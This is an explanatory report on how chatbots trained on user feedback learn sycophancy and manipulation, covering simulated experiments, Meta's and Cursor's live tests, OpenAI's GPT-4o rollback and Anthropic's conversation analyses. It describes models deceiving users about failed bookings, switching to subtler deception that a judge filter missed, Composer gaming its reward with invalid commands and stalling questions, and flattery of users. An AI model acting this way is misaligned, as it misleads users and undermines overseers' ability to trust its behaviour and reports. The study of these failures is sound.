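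Williams and colleagues also tested four versions of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and could veto it before the chatbot learned from it. One had the model judge whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and another gave it a written set of principles to apply. A third had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation that scored above 2. The last used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was consistently the best.

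In the booking setting, filtering changed how the chatbot deceived users. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie users would have discovered anyway, and learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge did not flag this, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Because the filter removed the cruder lies, subtler deception was then the best way to earn a high rating.

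The therapy and politics settings had a different problem. There the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder than the chatbot's usual output. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. Williams and colleagues infer that it generalised from borderline examples that the judge classified as harmless. So even a filter that is usually right about individual conversations may not stop the chatbot from learning harmful behaviour.

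Reviewers could also check a model by reading its reasoning. Williams and colleagues gave a therapy model, trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable, a private scratchpad to reason in before answering. In its notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It had never used a scratchpad during training, so it had not learned these justifications to please a reader. A reviewer who believed the notes would conclude that the model meant well. However, such notes do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about its intent.

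### Evidence since 2024

Williams and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour rose in those too. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempts to optimise over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. It is hard to predict how a current model would respond. Better safety training might make it more resistant, or it might detect a user's weaknesses sooner.

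Meta and Cursor have since published live tests in which models gamed real users' feedback, but the gaming was milder. Neither company reported checking whether its models treated vulnerable people differently, so these tests neither confirm nor refute the finding about the 2%.

### Meta's test with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and they may only mean that people who already like a chatbot both click hearts and come back. Retention data also doesn't measure whether the conversations did those people any good.

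In the live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts was the one that kept saying goodbye. Its other changes also matter, as do those of the middle version, which had a weight of 0.1, because a company would be more likely to release something like the middle version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
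| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues think the middle version strikes a healthy balance and saw no gaming in it. The table only partly supports this. The middle version did not repeat its goodbyes turn after turn, but it used the word almost three times as often as the baseline, and it gave slightly more unsafe answers than the version with the heavier weight. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model therefore already tended to close conversations at the lower weight, though in a way few readers would notice.

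The middle version's gain in hearts is also much less certain than the 28% increase. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to each version, and one user may send many prompts. Allowing for this would widen the interval, and the gain might then no longer be statistically significant.

Both trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People in distress are likely to have those kinds of conversations, and in Williams and colleagues' simulation, the model that learned to target vulnerable users was trained on therapy-like conversations. Han and colleagues did not measure how the people in these conversations fared afterwards.

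### Cursor's coding assistants

Coding offers a more favourable test, because a programmer can usually see whether a suggestion works. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion, and each choice becomes training data. In a simplified version of the reward, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and gets 0 if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

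0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Under a simplified version of the reward, Tab does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The actual reward also depended on the suggestion's length and on further edits elsewhere in the code. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed nearly the same, and the benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they did not want. The article does not report any cases of Tab gaming the reward.

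Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks, gamed its reward in two ways. It learns only partly from programmers' reactions, and Cursor has to write rules that turn events in the software into scores. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

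Discarding examples had a similar weakness in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where a vetoed conversation brought the chatbot neither reward nor penalty. Counting such examples as failures worked for Cursor, but in the simulations it was only sometimes better than discarding them. This is probably because software can identify a broken command with certainty, while a judge model can be wrong about whether a remark is manipulative.

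Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to finish a job will complain. Each attempt to game the reward then works like a bug report. They add that this works only if the reward captures what users want. For code, it comes fairly close, but users who are being flattered have no reason to complain.

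Composer 1.5 showed modest gains in an A/B test. Its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures about its own product without sample sizes or margins of error, but it also volunteered the two cases of gaming, which makes its account more credible.

### How people rate flattering advice

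Williams and colleagues had to assume that some people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on human participants. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone in their life and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to treat the behaviour of half the participants as reasonable and justified, and the behaviour of the rest as unreasonable and unjustified.

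When the chatbot told people they were justified, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have preferred this version, even though it made people less willing to repair the relationship.

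The difference in quality was less than half a point on a seven-point scale, but hard optimisation can magnify even a small difference, as it did with the two hypothetical answers in the previous section. Cheng and colleagues did not train any model on their ratings, so their experiment cannot show how large the effect would be.

The version of the study published in *Science* in March 2026 added another experiment and raised the number of participants to 2,405 (Cheng et al., 2026). In the two experiments with invented conflicts, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. The supportive reply left them 62% and 43% more convinced that they were right, and 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. The results were much the same whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical.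 They also did not depend on whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it, so labelling advice as AI-written would probably not protect people.

Participants were poor at recognising flattery. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that people called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Users who mistake agreement for impartial judgement will not use the thumbs-down button to correct the chatbot's flattery.

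The live experiment had no balanced chatbot, which is an important weakness. The critical version had to condemn the participant's behaviour whatever the facts were, and the researchers had picked conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault. Some of the 9% gap may therefore reflect a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism. People might have rated a tactful and even-handed adviser at least as highly as the flattering one. The experiment also measured what people intended to do after one conversation about a fairly minor dispute, and the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised.

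Cheng and colleagues also measured how common such answers are. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. For open-ended requests for advice, the rates count only answers that clearly took a side, which for a typical model were 885 of about 3,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

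### Raters who believe wrong answers

People can also give bad feedback because they do not know that an answer is wrong. To study this, Wen and colleagues tested models that had learned from people's judgements of answers to factual and coding questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). According to Williams and colleagues' summary, the models learned to mislead evaluators into giving incorrect feedback. The study is now old, but it used real people as evaluators, unlike the simulations with vulnerable users.

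Those evaluators did not take part in the conversation, and Williams and colleagues think this should make them harder to game than users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal their opinions, moods and weaknesses during the conversation and then judge the result. A model trained on their feedback therefore has both the information and the incentive to tailor its answers to one person's weaknesses.

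### Complaints as training data

Sincere and accurate feedback can still be hard to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on praise and complaints they had detected in public conversation logs. They began with the simplest method, which encourages answers that users praised and discourages those that drew complaints. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna's score dropped from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from one collection of logs and to 24.3 with feedback from the other. Mistral's score, which started at −19.0, barely changed with the first collection and rose to 11.7 with the second.

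A complaint often explains what was wrong with an answer, and a thumbs-down loses that information. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. In one condition it was given the complaint, and in the other it was given only the original request. They then trained small models on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, the models trained on rewrites informed by complaints scored higher in three of four comparisons. On WildBench they scored lower in all four. In one of these, Mistral scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without.

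A complaint reflects what one user wanted at one moment, and addressing it may not improve the answer to the original request. Suppose someone asks for a summary and then objects that it leaves out the costs. A model trained on the corrected summary learns to add costs to summaries for people who never mentioned them. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the results on WildBench, where requests already contain clear instructions, which a model may follow less closely if it guesses at unspoken wishes. Complaints did seem to help within a conversation. A reward model that took the complaint into account scored the chatbot's second attempt higher than its first in 58% of cases in one collection and 74% in the other.

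These experiments used small models, and GPT-4 graded the answers. A large developer would have more feedback and better ways of cleaning it. Still, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of randomly chosen answers, made without feedback, did at least as well on WildBench as its rewrites of answers that users had complained about. The complaints therefore added nothing in that comparison, and the benefit came from the stronger model.

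### The case for user feedback

Developers have good reasons to use this feedback despite its faults. Paid raters follow the company's guidelines, and their priorities may differ from those of the product's users. Simulated users are no substitute either, since Jackson and colleagues find that simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the computer they work on. Real users can show a developer that an answer was unhelpful in ways that neither a rater nor a judge model would notice, as *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* also suggests.

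User feedback is also easier to learn from than its simplicity suggests. Reward models usually train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas users rate a single answer with a click and never see an alternative. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset, so that their reward model trained on only one answer per prompt, labeled good or bad. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two answers fell by only 3%. The main difficulty with clicks is therefore what people choose to reward, which a more elaborate rating form would not change.

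The clearest successes come from Cursor, where users can check the result and the company tests each new version before release. Cursor also had someone watching the right figure when Composer's rate of edits began to fall. Meta trained for hearts alongside safety and helpfulness, and its researchers saw where the gaming became obvious by trying several weights. They suggest a stricter rule for future work that would count hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn nothing. The rule would protect less against flattery, because an evaluator may well find flattery helpful.

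### What simulated users and short trials cannot show

A developer cannot learn from the simulations how many real people reward harmful answers, because Williams and colleagues chose the 2% themselves. They also found that language models were very bad at giving occasional thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as a person would, so they used ratings out of 10 and treated the extremes as clicks. A real chatbot might learn something else if the people who click are unlike the people who would give extreme ratings. In most settings, the same model served as both the chatbot and its simulated user, and as the user it may reward persuasion that would not work on a human.

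Simulated users are increasingly used outside research on manipulation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe a growing body of work in which researchers consider simulated users a promising way to optimise language models. When a developer trains a model this way, it no longer matters whether the simulated users are realistic, because a model that learns to exploit them will also exploit real people.

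Live trials avoid that problem but still collect feedback before most consequences occur. Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Even a year-long trial would miss a gambling debt or the end of a friendship unless the company looked for such outcomes, and chatbot companies can rarely observe them.

Averages across all users can hide targeting as well. Suppose a new version manipulates 2% of users, who respond with twice as many thumbs-ups, and nothing changes for the other 98%. If both groups had clicked equally often before, the A/B test will show a 2% rise in thumbs-ups overall. That is close to the improvements Cursor reported for Composer, and most companies would take it as a reason to release the new version.

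## A developer's own account: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people so heavily. Williams and colleagues had produced a similar effect with simulated users five months earlier. OpenAI had put the update through every kind of check it then had, and it described what each one found in two posts published within about a week of the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds much that the posts leave out, drawing on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

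### From the first emails to the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails about ChatGPT. The senders described extraordinary conversations in which the chatbot seemed to know them better than any person did and to reveal secrets of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails "got it on our radar". The senders were delighted, and any automatic count of satisfied users would have included them, so it took a person to recognize their emails as a warning.

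Meanwhile, the company was preparing its next update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

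OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Complaints started right away, and some users baited the chatbot to show how far its flattery would go. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, recounts that another user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

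OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A developer can do this without retraining the model, but it has a more limited effect on answers than retraining does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

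### OpenAI's explanation

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" toward sycophancy when combined. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

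This is the problem of combined rewards in a real product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer version, in which staff found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The three versions are compatible, but the hedged one is the safest because OpenAI made several changes at once. To learn how much each of three changes contributed, alone and with the others, the company would have to train and compare eight models. It reports no such comparison in its posts.

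It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that thumbs data had apparently not influenced the model in this way before, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. According to Mint, people involved in the training said that the company had already shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The model had therefore been learning from users' approval well before April, and the thumbs data was an additional signal.

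### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour. None of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company's researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The omission is hard to excuse as a failure of foresight, because staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

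A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the release. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch, and it might have treated a bad sycophancy score the same way.

The A/B test favoured the update, but it was not an independent check, because OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, among other figures, and had just trained the model to earn them. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether the ratings were worth pursuing. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

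Return rates were also poor evidence that a new version was good for people. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, helped introduce regular tracking of how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial among colleagues, who asked why it would matter. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, but either way frequent use was not a sign that people were doing well.

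Doubts arose only in the hands-on testing, and the two accounts of it differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

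The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule a vague concern than a warning about a specific fault that breaks the company's own rules. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. Outsiders cannot tell how clear the warning was without seeing the messages.

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it based on subjective impressions alone. It released the update because users who tried it liked it, and it now calls this "the wrong call". Staff could also have taken a few more days to measure what the testers had noticed. Suppose the share of flattering answers had doubled from 10% to 20%. Labelling about 200 conversations from each version would have given staff an 80% chance of detecting the change. For the same chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point, they would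 have needed about 15,000 from each.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to an update from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman had complained on X that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. Mint also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that had come with GG. GPT-4o stayed the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

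The new thumbs signal cannot explain why GG was sycophantic, because OpenAI introduced that signal in the April update. Earlier training on users' choices between answers is a plausible cause, though no published test isolates its effect. The rollback removed the widely noticed excess but left a milder form of sycophancy in place.

### What complaints caught and what they missed

The episode can be read as users catching a problem that the checks had missed. OpenAI began the rollback four days after it began the release. It concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its evaluations miss. Users' complaints worked quickly here because the fault was easy to see. Anyone could reproduce it by asking a silly question, post the answer and compare it with how ChatGPT had behaved the week before.

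The other reading starts from the March emails, which arrived about a month before HH. Some may have concerned a version older than GG, which came out in late March. People continued to use GG through the spring and summer, and the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits. One cannot tell from those cases whether GG caused the crises, or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI could not find out either. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

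The first reading is right about faults that annoy people. Those who mocked HH had recognised the flattery, so they were probably at less risk from it than the people who had written to Altman in March. For the second reading, there is firm evidence that OpenAI was not looking for harm, but weaker evidence about how much it missed. The second reading is more serious for oversight, because complaints about HH, however many, would not have alerted OpenAI to users who were pleased with GG.

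The complaints also came too late to have any effect before every ChatGPT user had the new model. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance and put too little in the release notes about what had changed.

### How far to trust the post-mortem

OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy and that it launched the update despite its own testers' doubts. These embarrassing admissions are the most credible part of its account, because a company gains little by inventing them and the employees who spoke to the Times support both. Willison compared the longer post to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

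The comparison works less well for causes. After an outage, engineers can often reproduce the fault, repair one component and confirm that the fault has gone. OpenAI published no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. It also did not publish the weights of the reward signals, figures from the A/B test or sycophancy scores for HH or GG. It wrote the longer post within a week of starting the rollback, while it was still trying to understand what had gone wrong. The experiments on training with user feedback make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

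A company also decides where its account of a failure begins and ends. OpenAI's two posts present the problem as starting with the April update. They mention neither the March emails nor Altman's view that more than one update had been too sycophantic. Someone who read only the posts would reasonably conclude that the rollback had solved the problem. The posts also could not establish how many people the model had harmed, because OpenAI had not measured that.

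### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase, and explain even small updates. Its first post had promised to let users choose between personalities and to use feedback in a way that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

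The company has kept several of these promises. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025, and by autumn customers could choose personalities such as "candid" or "quirky". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluation sets made for an October 2025 update, including one on emotional reliance.

Offline testing has also moved closer to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically to estimate rates of forbidden content and deceptive behaviour before release. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns of significant biases in some estimates. The card also mentions early testing by nearly 200 early-access partners, which is narrower than an alpha phase open to ordinary users.

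Outsiders cannot easily check the promise about long-term satisfaction, and keeping it may not help much. If a developer measures satisfaction by whether people come back, HH would have passed, because users returned to it more often.

The most important promise is to run launch-blocking tests, and the evidence on them is mixed. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model must pass them before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these evaluations after its agents broke into another company's systems, so they address a different danger from flattery.

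An August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models is a closer parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on simulated conversations in which a model plays a difficult user and graders check every answer. In the self-harm conversations, the share of answers that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate of violations tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model because its online experiments showed no increase in bad answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

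The company had better grounds for this decision than for the one in April 2025. The online experiments tested for the harm itself rather than for users' approval, the simulations were deliberately hard, and the model still did better on them than the version two updates earlier, which had scored 85.2%. But the company had again released a model despite a worrying pre-launch result because live results looked good. The card does not give the size of the online experiments, and a small trial can easily miss a rare fault.

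Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Mint reports that officials said one reason was the difficulty of containing its potential for harm.

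### Sycophancy in later models: the company's figures

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw a bad response. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). The company also checked a random sample of real answers in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paid users.

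Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in the offline test. The test used messages that could provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. The A/B figures come from ordinary traffic but give only the relative change. If 10% of GPT-4o's answers had been sycophantic, a fall of 69% would leave about 3%, which is still many answers across hundreds of millions of users.

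OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This kind of penalty is recommended in theoretical work, but it makes the later scores harder to interpret because a model can learn to satisfy the grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that such training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing.

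OpenAI has since reported on related problems. It says that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The card for the August 2026 update has sections on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers of the card cannot tell whether the 2025 improvement has lasted.

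### Independent tests

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Kimi K2, play a person drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience in 14 scenarios. To test ChatGPT as ordinary users use it, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns and graded every answer. GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This supports the direction of OpenAI's claim, but the two measures differ too much for their similar ratios to confirm each other. GPT-5 did only slightly better on helpful behaviour such as pushing back, and the researchers conclude that it "remains sycophantic and rarely pushes back".

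They ran the same scenarios through the API, the connection that software developers and most researchers use. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. An outside test through the API can therefore make the product look better or worse than it is. One API endpoint reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart, so results may soon be out of date even if the model's name stays the same. The study is small, with 14 conversations for each model and connection, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. It also used temporary chats, which would not show the effects of long-term memory.

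Other independent research found a similar improvement. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation and placed GPT-4o in the high-risk, low-safety group. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.2 did substantially better in that research. It also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence. Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media praised the model's advice but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

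Most of these tests concern people in crisis or losing touch with reality, where sycophancy does the most obvious damage. There is much less independent evidence about everyday advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, as Hindustan Times notes, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. That average doesn't show how GPT-5 itself behaved. In September 2026, a reporter for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* told ChatGPT in separate chats that social media had made people happier and that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first opinion and replied "Broadly, yes" to the second. Two chats are weak evidence, and the second opinion may be better supported. The reporter also found ChatGPT users on Reddit who thought the flattery had only become harder to detect.

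## What large-scale analysis of real conversations shows

Most independent tests of ChatGPT after the rollback used scripted or simulated conversations, because outsiders cannot see users' current conversations. Developers can see them, but their staff can read only a tiny part because of privacy and the volume of text. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore used language models to read, summarise, label and count conversations, and people look mostly at the results.

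### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude. A model first summarises a few attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description. Clio arranges the clusters, which may number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore on a map. The analyst can colour the map to show, for example, how fast each cluster is growing or how often Claude refused.

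Clio instructs the models that write its summaries and descriptions to leave out private details. It discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, then uses another model to remove descriptions that still contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the remaining clusters.

In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, Clio could process 300,000 conversations, which would take one reviewer sixteen years to read, for less than $150.

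When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can then trace a suspicious cluster to particular accounts and read flagged conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and banned the accounts. Anthropic does not punish users on the basis of a cluster alone. It also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after it enabled Claude to operate a computer, and before the 2024 American elections. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that the company still uses the tool, now under the name Anthropic Insights.

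These cases all concern misuse by users. Faults in the model are harder to find this way, because Clio groups conversations by an attribute the analyst chooses. If that attribute is the user's task, sycophantic answers about a business plan, a poem and a family quarrel will fall into three different clusters, none of which will look unusual. To find sycophancy, the analyst has to choose an attribute that describes the chatbot's behaviour.

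### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, asked that kind of question. Their Anthropic-led study applied Clio's methods to 1,499,397 randomly chosen Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or that the person's value judgements or actions do not reflect his or her own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

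- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make decisions, or write messages, that ought to express the user's own values.

Each form has four levels, from none to severe. In a mild case of reality distortion, the chatbot is sycophantic or lets a small error pass. In a moderate case it validates questionable beliefs, and in a severe case it confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information.

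Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these for potential harm. Where it rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user's regret.

| | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
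|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.5% | none found |
| Action distortion | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

(The middle column is calculated from the number of conversations that the researchers clustered, so the true shares may be slightly higher.)

The severe rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

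Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality through sycophantic validation, while outright fabrication was rare. Typically the user stated a belief, Claude endorsed it emphatically, and the user built on the endorsement. In one cluster of conversations, Claude answered claims of being stalked or watched with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The distortions most often concerned what a third person thought or felt, and that person could neither correct the account nor rate the answer.

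Some users acted on what Claude told them by ending relationships, confronting supposed conspirators or sending messages it had drafted. Many of those who sent messages later said the words had not been their own, but most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. The rates in the last column are probably too low because the researchers could count only people who revealed the outcome in the same conversation.

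These figures exclude much everyday sycophancy because the study classes it as mild. The low rates of severe cases are therefore compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that chatbots endorse users' actions far more often than people do.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also applied their severity ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This held for all three forms of disempowerment and was consistent across topics.

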